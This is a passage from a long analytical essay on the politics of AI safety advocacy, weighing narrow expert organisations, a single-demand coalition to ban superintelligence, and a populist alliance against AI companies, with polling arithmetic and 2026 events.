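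The charge spread widely a year later. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts accusing people who warn about AI of running a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign". The argument persuaded several politicians and reached the White House. Johnston presents evidence that industry insiders and political groups were promoting it, but concedes that many organisations warning about AI are well funded. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

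Leicht was right to expect the accusation, but avoiding a mass movement might not have prevented it. The backlash Johnston describes followed a resignation rather than a march. Wang's list of those involved includes philanthropies and research nonprofits as well as political action committees and advocacy groups, so an expert organisation that had followed Leicht's advice could still have been on it.

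It is also unclear how much harm the accusation does. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that association with a partisan does not hurt a popular cause. When Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed. garrison also notes that Trump retreated on tariffs despite intensely partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular. These examples concern unpopular messengers, though, so they don't show how voters react when they learn that someone paid for a protest.

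Money given openly through political action committees may be less of a liability because the committees don't pretend to be a spontaneous movement, though critics can still say they buy influence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that safety groups' committees had become major funders in the midterms by mid-October 2026.

### Protesters, experts and environmentalism

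Leicht also expects experts to take the blame for protesters' excesses. Most people know little about the AI safety field, so what they see on the news will shape their view of it. He recalls the damage from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor to effective altruist causes who was convicted of fraud. He accepts that radical activists can help more moderate groups with similar aims, but only if the public can tell the two apart. He thinks shared donors make that unlikely.

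Opponents could use the April 2026 attack on Altman's home in this way, because the suspect had reportedly posted in PauseAI's forum. Anthropic and OpenAI still gave outside evaluators more access that autumn. This is only mild evidence against Leicht's argument, because technical evaluators are probably the experts people are least likely to confuse with protesters.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about what activism would do to the safety community. During an online debate about pausing AI, he described two futures. In one, safety groups attract the best young AI researchers, who enjoy studying the models and can staff government agencies once the public demands regulation. In the other, the community becomes more like the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of those with the most relevant skills, and its members treat gloom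 as proof of seriousness. Ngo said someone had already told a friend of his that AI researchers were "worse than Hitler".

Ngo argued that environmentalists often block some of the most valuable work on climate change, including nuclear power and land use reform. He said AI activists might likewise obstruct interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. He quoted, as an early sign, a critic who said that interpretability research might help companies make unsafe products look safe. When another participant asked him to, Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI. He admitted exaggerating both futures and said he wanted activists to consider their effect on the community's culture, not to stop campaigning.

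One reply was that safety researchers might make steady progress but too slowly to matter, or might draw talented people into making AI more capable, while a movement like environmentalism might bring together varied interest groups, win national laws and direct hundreds of billions of dollars to useful technology. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy, but he thought safety research would be harder to speed up that way because its progress is harder to measure and money is less of a constraint.

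His warning applies most clearly to a ban on certain kinds of research. Ngo pointed out that even specialists disagree about which work makes AI safer and which makes it more capable, since the same people often do both. Officials would have to draw that line to impose a ban, and activists who distrusted the companies might press them to draw it strictly. Opponents of the safety movement make a related complaint. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate control of it.

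### Narrow organisations instead

Leicht would replace the mass movement with separate organisations, each representing a constituency on an issue its members already care about. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could represent workers threatened by automation or artists whose work trains AI models. A single-issue group is harder to capture, and its mistakes reflect less on AI safety researchers because few people think of it as a safety group. Leicht wants safety donors to distance themselves publicly from movement-building and expert organisations to stay away from protests.

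Leicht's proposal would leave one of the problems he raises unsolved if the same donors funded the narrow groups. A youth or artists' organisation that turned out to depend on AI safety money could look more like a front than PauseAI does, since PauseAI states its purpose in its name. Leicht says the groups must credibly represent their constituencies, which probably requires members who can overrule the funders.

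In March 2026 he proposed a three-step plan for the experts. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers. They would then build a closely supervised market for independent audits, and finally pass narrow laws to fix whatever problems the auditors found. The rebuttal to his essay raises the possibility that the auditors might find that only a global pause would be safe enough. Someone who already believes that has no reason to wait for the audits. The second step advanced in late 2026, when six companies agreed to hire outside auditors. But they agreed during a loud public argument about AI, so this is weak evidence of what experts could have achieved by working quietly on their own.

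### What donors' money changes

John Sherman, who came to AI risk from outside the field and runs a YouTube channel about it, was furious at the original essay. He told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who talks about the greatest danger to people's families, and that no mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. Leicht answered that anyone was welcome to take part, but he objected to insiders "building and incubating" popular engagement as a strategy. He said that if people would organise anyway, nobody needed to build the movement for them.

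The astroturfing argument therefore has little force against a movement funded by its members. Opponents would also find it harder to blame experts for what protesters do if the two groups had different donors, although a shared vocabulary might still connect them. The other arguments apply regardless of who funds the movement. Volunteers can cling to an outdated demand, misread a setback as a victory or turn to a different cause, and their insults would put off Ngo's researchers just as much.

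Donors' money could reduce some of these dangers, because it pays for staff who follow the technology and keep the message consistent. If safety donors withdrew, the movement would look more genuine, but AI safety advocates would have less influence over its demands. Leicht accepts losing that influence because he doubts the advocates could steer the movement far enough to matter.

### Leicht's views in 2026

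By spring 2026 Leicht took it for granted that AI would become a major political subject. In *Seductive Salience*, published that April, he warned that once it did, policy would depend more on the economy and the public mood than on what AI was doing. He recommended keeping subjects that need precise rules, such as the safety of the most advanced models, out of public attention for as long as possible. For subjects that would attract attention anyway, such as jobs, he recommended that advocates prepare good policies early, so they would be ready when politicians looked for them.

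Leicht conceded more to campaigners than he had in 2025. He wrote that public attention works very well for stopping a law, because opponents need only agree that they dislike it, and that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution to displaced workers, cannot pass without public attention. He also accepted that if AI companies refuse every compromise, advocates of regulation are acting rationally when they turn to the public. He admitted that the democratic objection to his advice "keeps me up", but answered that elected representatives deserve some time to work on a solution, which voters can then judge.

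*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries that tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action. They also lowered support for the most extreme petitions. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to build a movement, but they also suggest that politicising AI may produce less extremism than Leicht fears. Messages about extinction might have different effects.

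In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht still called an indefinite pause "a really bad idea" that no politician would risk because it would crash the stock market. But he now saw merit in a modest, coordinated slowdown that moved some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He also thought that a broad populist base, and even some moderates, might support slower data centre construction. In March he had stressed how quickly moderate Democrats rejected the Sanders bill, whose critics included Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman. His main remaining worry was that China could use a slowdown to catch up in chipmaking unless a treaty limited that too. He thought such a treaty would be extremely hard to verify.

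## The case for a wide coalition with a single demand

Leicht prefers small organisations because he expects the members of a large alliance to trade away one another's demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a large alliance, and they would prevent such trades by limiting it to a single demand. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, an online supplement to their book, they ask only for a ban on superintelligence.

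Some people thought a simpler message against AI in general would work better, so they wanted campaigners to oppose AI art or robotic weapons too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the coalition won't survive if members must first agree on a list of other questions. They don't discuss whether those things are bad, and they welcome people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They say that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity" and that anyone who cares about one of these subjects should campaign on it separately.

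Their precedent is the Cold War. Each side considered the other a grave threat, but both treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat that they could reduce together. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. However, both governments already feared nuclear war, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, whereas many of the officials who would have to ban superintelligence don't yet believe it is dangerous. The precedent is good evidence that enemies can act on a shared fear, but it offers little evidence about how campaigners could create one.

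### The arithmetic of joint demands

In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, about 64% of Americans said nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. If campaigners added a second demand that 60% of people support, the share supporting both could range from 24%, if everyone backs at least one demand, to 60%, if everyone who backs the second also backs the first. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 38% of the public (60% of the 64%) would support both, which is a minority even though each demand has majority support on its own.

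The second demand can also change who is left. Suppose the two parties have equal numbers of supporters, who back the ban equally but differ sharply over the second demand, and that the two opinions are unrelated within each party:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back the ban | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Back the second demand | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Back both | 58% | 19% | 38% |

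The total is still 38%, but three-quarters of the people who back both demands are now Democrats. By adding one popular demand, the campaigners have turned a cause with equal support in both parties into a mostly Democratic one.

In February 2026 the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters and found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 72% wanted companies held legally responsible for harm. The share who hold all three views must be between 14% and 69%. It would be 36% if the views were unrelated, but it is probably well above that, because people who distrust AI companies on one subject tend to distrust them on others. A pollster could find the true figure by counting the people who said yes to all three.

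These sums assume that people leave a coalition over any demand they don't share. Voters don't treat political parties that way, and experiments would have to test whether they treat campaigns about AI that way. The sums also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose only 2% of those who back the ban would give up an evening for it, while 10% of those who back both demands would, because the second concerns a data centre near their homes. About 1.3% of the public would then be activists for the single demand, and 3.8% for the pair. Finally, the second demand may attract people who had no opinion about superintelligence but will accept a ban as part of the package. Advocates of a populist alliance count on this.

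### From one demand to thirty-three

The Future of Life Institute has tried both approaches. On 22 October 2025 it launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Besides Bannon and Susan Rice, the signers include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later listed about 134,000.

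Even one sentence left room for disagreement about its meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the sentence as long as no developer can show that superintelligence would be safe. Their supporters would disagree once a company presented its evidence and someone had to decide whether it was good enough.

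The institute's next document was a bundled platform, which joins several demands. The institute's allies met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to ratify a text written over several workshops, and it published the text as the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and company accountability. One principle is the prohibition on superintelligence. Others would require labels on AI-generated content, deny AI systems legal personhood, refuse bailouts to AI companies and introduce criminal penalties for some executives.

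A very broad range of organisations signed, which suggests that not every extra demand drives people away. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), the institute's press release, lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, and so did Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate. PauseAI also signed, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Soares's organisation.

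The bundle of principles was easier to accept than its length suggests. Signers agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so Project Liberty Institute could sign while warning in a note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Many of the principles, such as sharing AI's benefits broadly, are also hard to oppose. The declaration follows part of Yudkowsky and Soares's advice by taking no position on several of the subjects most likely to divide allies: data centres, copyright, self-driving cars and most military uses of AI.

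On 15 September 2026 the institute brought some of these allies together at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted executive action because he thought Congress would take too long, and he also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, proposed an "FDA for AI", according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). The FDA is the American agency that decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

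A single-demand coalition lets its members disagree about everything else, but Sanders and Bannon disagree about how to carry out the demand itself. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had just told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Sanders would address that concern with a treaty, and Bannon would address it by denying China chips. A chip ban might give the United States leverage in treaty talks, or it might persuade China not to hold them. The two men can share a stage without settling this disagreement, but anyone drafting a law would have to choose between their approaches.

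### Keeping friends of technology inside

A single demand also leaves room for people who like technology. Mowshowitz explained why this might matter in his 2023 essay "The Dial of Progress". The economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had recently dismissed warnings about AI with arguments that Mowshowitz thought far too weak for such intelligent people. He theorized that they, and others like them, doubted that public debate could handle fine distinctions.

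In this view, society has a general willingness to let people build things without asking permission, whether houses, power stations or software. Allowing more in one field raises that willingness in all of them, and any restriction lowers it. Anyone who warns about extinction therefore helps to lower it, whatever exception they intend. The resulting laws would slow useful technology, favour established companies and still fail to address the real danger. Someone who believes this has a reason to argue loudly for progress everywhere, including in AI, and to leave any work on extinction risk to quiet conversations among experts.

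Mowshowitz thought the theory was incomplete but partly true. His example was the Covid pandemic, when one camp always wanted more precautions and the other a return to normal. But some people kept asking what each measure did, and policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings slowly became more sensible. He argued that politicians have a reason to choose the sensible version of a policy only if some people will support that version and oppose the foolish one.

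He wanted faster progress in almost everything. He thought that if people had better housing, more energy and a growing economy, they would feel less need to push AI as fast as possible and could be more careful. He proposed a trade in which people who fear AI and people who fear stagnation would work together on the progress both want and discuss honestly how to avoid extinction. An advocate who opposes self-driving cars and AI art as well as superintelligence has little to offer in such a trade, and confirms the suspicion that such advocates really oppose progress itself.

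The theory has weaknesses. One commenter on the essay pointed out that Andreessen had opposed new housing, which fits poorly with his belief in a single dial. Another suggested that the belief is self-fulfilling, because the dial exists only as long as enough people act as if it does. That would strengthen the case for a narrow demand, since every technology enthusiast who backs a ban on superintelligence makes the single dial less believable.

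ControlAI, a British campaign group that also signed the declaration, uses this approach with politicians. It asks members of Parliament to sign a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had signed, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. The statement was probably easier to sign because binding regulation is a weaker demand than a ban.

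The Pro-Human declaration is less welcoming to technology enthusiasts. Its preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and in the press release Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project". Some AI safety advocates hope safe AI will one day change human life profoundly. Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, nevertheless signed both documents, so the language didn't drive away every technology enthusiast.

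### Cheap signatures and an abstract danger

Signing a statement takes little effort and commits the signer to nothing. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause attracted wide publicity, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley did not heed it. The 2025 statement has a somewhat better record. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the day after the Assembly. But Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown themselves, so the signatures may have had little influence on these politicians.

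Bannon risks his standing with Trump's supporters when he appears with Sanders, so his signature is more informative than that of an actor whose fans already agree. The institute also began an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina early in 2026.

A ban on something nobody has built may also fail to motivate many people. The institute seems to have thought so too, since it called the advertising campaign "Protect What's Human" and its invited guests at the Assembly included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders spoke there about tens of millions of lost jobs. The AI bill on the House's schedule that week was meant to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres.

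Yudkowsky and Soares can accept most of this. Their rule limits what members must agree to, but members can still give their own reasons. A union leader can tell workers that a ban would protect their jobs, while a pastor tells a congregation that it would protect human dignity. The harder problem is that an organisation usually needs something for its own members before it will spend money or ask people to protest. Unlike the one-sentence statement, the declaration gives unions, churches and parents such things.

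### Guilt by association

A wider coalition gives opponents more members to single out when they want to discredit it. In mid-September 2026, witnesses told a congressional panel that China was using bot networks, state media and groups inside the United States to turn Americans against AI infrastructure (IANS, *China targets US AI buildout*, 2026). A week later, two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits to campaign against data centres (Nomani and Mizell, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, 2026).

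These allegations concerned opponents of data centres, but Trump extended them to opponents of AI in general. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein 2026) describes a series of posts in which he traced opposition to AI to China. Two days after the posts began, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein believes the warning was aimed at AI's critics, although it named no particular protests. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, treats it as a general reminder about existing disclosure laws.

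Opponents can attack a wide coalition with inconsistent stories. On 17 September the *Washington Examiner* reported that allies of Anthropic, an American company, were backing supposedly independent groups that warn about AI (Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). On 3 October the same reporter's *Activist network wants you scared of AI* accused a network of left-wing activists of frightening Americans about AI while excusing its use by China (Crozier, 2026). A coalition that includes both kinds of group is open to both accusations. Open sign-up makes such attacks easier. The organisations listed under the declaration include a travel website, a research network on extraterrestrial intelligence and a Beijing law firm. A hostile journalist could make a headline of the law firm's signature, even though it is no evidence of state influence.

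A single-demand coalition has one good reply to its critics: its members have never claimed to agree about anything else. Bannon's presence also makes it harder to call the coalition a Chinese project, because he wants to cut off China's supply of chips. But this persuades only people who trust Bannon or notice that he is involved. Conservative outlets disowned Humans First even though it had a conservative chair.

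### Members who want more than a ban

Some possible allies object to what a single demand leaves out. A coalition that accepts narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) accepts most image generators, so artists who believe that companies trained those generators on stolen work may see little reason to join. In an online argument about PauseAI, a supporter said that a pause would help every cause opposed to AI. A critic answered that limiting the largest models would do almost nothing for people whose worries about AI don't involve extinction, and that halting image generators would hardly affect the risk of extinction.

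The critic is right about the harms existing systems already cause, since a ban on superintelligence would leave today's image generators running. The supporter has a better case on jobs, because a limit that kept companies from building much more capable models would also protect work that only those models could take over from people. An actor or a programmer might therefore gain more from the ban than an illustrator who has already lost commissions.

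AI ethics advocates often have a more basic objection, which is that they don't believe in the danger the ban is meant to prevent. When Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat in spring 2026, the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* devoted an episode to mocking "Bernie's descent into doomerism". People who think superintelligence is a sales pitch can't take a ban on it seriously, and a single-demand coalition asks for nothing else. A broader set of demands did better with at least one prominent critic of the industry. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, signed the declaration, which combines the ban with principles on privacy, monopoly and corporate liability.

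## The case for a populist alliance against the AI companies

Whittaker's signature suggests that limits on corporate power can win supporters that a ban on superintelligence alone would not. AI populists would put those limits at the centre of the campaign. Yudkowsky and Soares leave jobs, surveillance and children's safety out of their demand because allies disagree about them. Populists think the same few companies cause these problems and the risk of extinction, so they want a battle line between the public and the companies. They think campaigners who try to avoid that battle line are giving up public anger that could strengthen them.

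### One opponent for many harms

An early version of this argument came from within effective altruism. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, an essayist who worked on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) urged AI safety and AI ethics advocates to stop mocking each other. The essayist argued that both groups could object to a handful of companies making risky decisions for everyone else without oversight, even if they disagreed about whether AI was close to superintelligence or was a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together without understanding them. A stupid system could kill people if someone put it in charge of weapons, and a very clever one might escape control. People who feared either outcome had reason to want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny.

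The essayist thought AI ethics advocates were better at deflating the companies' claims, while AI safety advocates brought urgency and paid more attention to research itself. As a precedent, the essayist cited solar geoengineering, which much smaller coalitions had held back for at least a decade. But no large industry was selling geoengineering, whereas AI companies have customers and investors who will defend them.

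In November 2026 themayadecline, the former Mamdani campaign manager now at Guardrails Alliance, made a similar argument about profits. Any rule that meaningfully reduced the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also meaningfully reduce the companies' earnings, so they will resist it whatever they say about safety. OpenAI once presented itself as the responsible developer too, and Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy. In themayadecline's view, the struggle will last decades because the technology will keep advancing after the first law passes, so campaigners should welcome laws against AI's other harms, which also take money from their opponents.

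The essay describes this as the kind of fight that labour and the populist left have always led against corporate power. Climate campaigners have drawn a similar lesson. Felix de Simone, a PauseAI US organiser who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". Alexander had imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as friends, but de Simone pointed out that Exxon had knowingly lied about fossil fuels.

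Some people would also treat those close to the companies as opponents. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accuses effective altruists of being too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Guardrails Alliance doesn't go that far. According to Gage, its donors include AI industry employees, so it evidently counts some of the companies' staff as part of the public.

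### Would a pause cost the companies money?

The claim about profits is less certain than it looks, because racing is expensive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are spending money. If so, the companies might gain from a pause. Suppose two companies each earn $40 billion a year from customers and spend $30 billion training new models, and that a company that stops training alone loses all its customers to its rival. One company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, would then be:

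| | The rival keeps training | The rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| This company keeps training | 10 | 50 |
| This company stops | 0 | 40 |

Each company earns more by training, whatever the other does, so both train and each makes $10 billion. A law that stopped both from training would raise each company's profit to $40 billion. These made-up numbers leave out the much larger sums that investors hope to earn from superintelligence. A permanent ban would end those hopes, so the companies would probably fight it, as the Guardrails essay predicts. They might accept a temporary pause that applied to everyone. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, which is hard to explain if every useful restriction costs them money.

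That would give campaigners some reason to keep talking to the companies, but it wouldn't make the companies dependable allies. A company that supports a pause because training has become too expensive will stop supporting it when investors offer more money.

### Starting from what people already oppose

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that persuasion will never match the industry's money and political influence unless AI safety advocates ally with groups of people who can lend them power. Blavity reported that Guardrails Alliance had raised about $5 million when it launched and hoped for at least $15 million more, while Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million. By early November, the committees that favoured regulation had still outspent the pro-industry ones, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million on Gage's count. But one of the pro-regulation networks, Public First,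 ran largely on Anthropic's money. If the companies won't support rules that really restrain them, campaigners can't count on that money when they most need it.

McCoy thinks people will protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the "symptoms" and says the disease is that a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. Left-wing organisers often say that a campaign should centre the people it most concerns. McCoy defends this on practical grounds, arguing that those people will fight hardest.

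Turnout in early 2026 supports him. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March, demanding that AI companies pause if their rivals did too, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Meanwhile, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, and that opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The essay acknowledges that none of these groups was protesting against AI in the abstract.

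John Sherman agrees with McCoy, although his own main fear is extinction. He worked in television and video in Baltimore and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He argues that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and that advocates should run "full speed ahead" towards people who are worried about their children or a local data centre. He wants to make unsafe AI bad for business and recruit ordinary people to talk to their neighbours about it. The Center for AI Safety parted with him after he talked about burning down AI labs.

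Both men need some of the people who join over a data centre to end up supporting limits on the most powerful models. Gage's September guide describes such local harms as legitimate concerns in themselves and as "organizing gateways" to demands about power and wealth. No one knows how many people move from the local concerns to the broader demands. Transformer sided with McCoy and Sherman but conceded that there are no hard numbers to show that a broader movement would make regulation easier to pass. It also cited a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. That explains why Sherman wants to recruit people through other issues, but it also suggests that many of them will not go on to support limits on the most powerful models. An alliance could find out by asking members of data centre groups what they think of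 a ban on superintelligence, and asking them again after six months of joint campaigning.

Left-wing populists don't all believe in the goal either. Wimbish and Dayen ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy discusses the charge that the left is ceding AI to a populist right by dismissing it as "fancy autocomplete". Bracy thinks progressives could still define the politics of AI, but only once they settle on a consistent account of it. Jacobin argues for putting pressure on the companies through both organised labour and government regulation. It also warns the left not to dismiss whistleblowers as "tech bros" or call blue-collar workers class traitors. Insulting either group would hurt the campaign, because whistleblowers supply much of the evidence against the companies and construction workers may depend on the projects that a moratorium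 would stop.

### Populists on the right

National conservatives, who want government to defend the nation, the family and religion, have their own reasons for opposing AI companies. They fear mass unemployment, and they accuse technology companies of suppressing conservative opinions. They say chatbots ruin children's ability to think and offer them sexual companionship. Many also regard the hope of merging people with machines as an insult to God and human dignity. They object to being ruled by Silicon Valley executives who feel no loyalty to the country, and they don't accept that Americans must put up with all this to beat China. Bannon shares much of this outlook.

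Some of this concern may be shallow. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (April 2026), written for a British audience, described some in the Trump movement as "pivoting fast" to an agenda that would let them benefit from a wave of anti-AI feeling. Politicians on the left can be opportunists too, but while that feeling lasts, an opportunist's vote counts as much as anyone else's.

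Left and right agree most about data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and Gage treats these votes as a fight that put left-wing and right-wing populists on the same side. Left and right also agree that a few executives shouldn't decide what happens to everyone's children and jobs.

The left and the right find it harder to agree on remedies. If AI destroys millions of jobs, the left will want to share out the proceeds, while at least one prominent national conservative has warned of "UBI-based communism" (UBI is universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone). Left-wing critics want companies to stop their systems from discriminating against minorities, but the right suspects companies of using such corrections to silence conservatives. A worldwide limit on AI would need a treaty with China and probably international inspectors,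 but some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations.

AI safety advocates have argued about whether these differences matter. In one online discussion, a participant was happy to work with anyone who wanted companies to stop building AGI, whatever their reason. Another answered that allies need some confidence that their common interest will last. This participant thought many national conservatives were too loyal to Trump, and too annoyed that chatbots disagreed with them, to be trusted for long. AI companies could easily test that suspicion by making their chatbots more conservative. Religious leaders seemed steadier to the same participant because they treat human dignity as a principle.

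The two populist camps are better suited to blocking projects and laws than to designing policy. They can oppose a data centre, or a law that would override state rules, without agreeing on what should replace it. To design a treaty, they would have to settle their disagreements about China and international inspection.

### Extinction risk in the bargaining

Leicht objects that the allies will drop extinction risk once they start to bargain. In *The Flood*, he gives an example from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a bill that Leicht thought offered real safety gains in return for overriding many state laws on AI development. He accepts that safety advocates might have hoped for a better deal. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the bill's safety benefits. The group focused on the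 loss of state laws, which it linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

The example is a problem for both sides of the argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation belongs to the safety camp, so no populist partner had forced it to change the subject. Its advertisements suggest that a group may stop talking about catastrophe once it wants the public's attention, even before any bargaining begins. But some of the state laws it was defending also concern safety, which may be partly why it opposed the bill. Transformer reported in December that Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards.

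McCoy replied to Leicht that Congress will pass AI laws with or without safety advocates, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. If the safety movement stays out of politics, he warned, "its concerns will be left out". This is a good reason to join the bargaining, but safety advocates also need something that their allies want and would lose by ignoring them, which could be money, volunteers or expert advice.

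They could also settle terms early. In October 2026 Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A politician could keep a pledge that refers only to "safety" by backing a law on school chatbots, but would break a pledge that includes limits on training the most powerful models by later trading those limits away.

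### Popular measures and dangerous models

The Guardrails essay's argument requires both that effective safety rules cut profits and that rules that cut profits make people safer. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A company that loses its school contracts might cut its safety team, or it might borrow to replace the lost revenue, since the leading developers already rely on investors to pay for much of their training. A campaign would probably slow them more by convincing investors that governments won't let anyone profit from superintelligence than by slightly reducing this year's sales.

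Blocking data centres is more direct, because companies need them to train models. But companies also use data centres to serve customers, so one that is short of computing power can raise its prices, serve fewer people and carry on training. It will be tempted to do so if it believes the next model will decide the race. It can also build somewhere else. Opponents had stalled, blocked or delayed $286 billion of construction by the end of March 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how much training they prevented.

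A "token tax", which would charge for the fragments of text (tokens) that a language model reads and writes, has a similar weakness. Gage describes it as the insiders' way of applying the same pressure, meant to get AI companies to negotiate. Unless the tax also covered a company's use of its own models, it would make selling AI more expensive without affecting the internal research that worries safety advocates most.

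Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch, thinks such complaints show a lack of seriousness. He argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) that people in an emergency don't demand precision. Cancer patients accept chemotherapy even though it makes their hair fall out and weakens their immune systems, and in 1812 Russians burned their own land to starve Napoleon's army. In his view, safety advocates who truly expect a catastrophe should be willing to sacrifice some of the policies they prefer.

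This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a measure merely because it is crude or would also slow useful technology. But patients accept chemotherapy because it kills cancer cells. Hauser says a response to a crisis should "wholly address" the main problem, and a data centre moratorium might not address it at all if companies used their remaining chips for training. Populists can still defend the moratorium as a way to make companies negotiate, provided someone asks for limits on training in those negotiations.

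### Partisan friends

A populist campaign could also drive Republicans away. Guardrails Alliance's unbeaten record in November came mostly against Republicans, in a very good year for Democrats. A Republican will be president until January 2029, and Congress cannot negotiate a treaty with China on its own. The Trump administration has already attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

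On 30 November garrison argued that advocates worry too much about this. A more hostile right would be bad, garrison agreed, but a politician who takes up a popular issue looks better and the issue looks no worse. Besides Trump's retreat on tariffs and the right's agreement with Sanders about Flock's cameras, garrison cited Trump's retreat over what the post calls the "Minneapolis occupation", a large federal immigration operation in the city. Garrison also argued that Republican attacks on President Biden's unpopular border policy didn't make him want a looser one.

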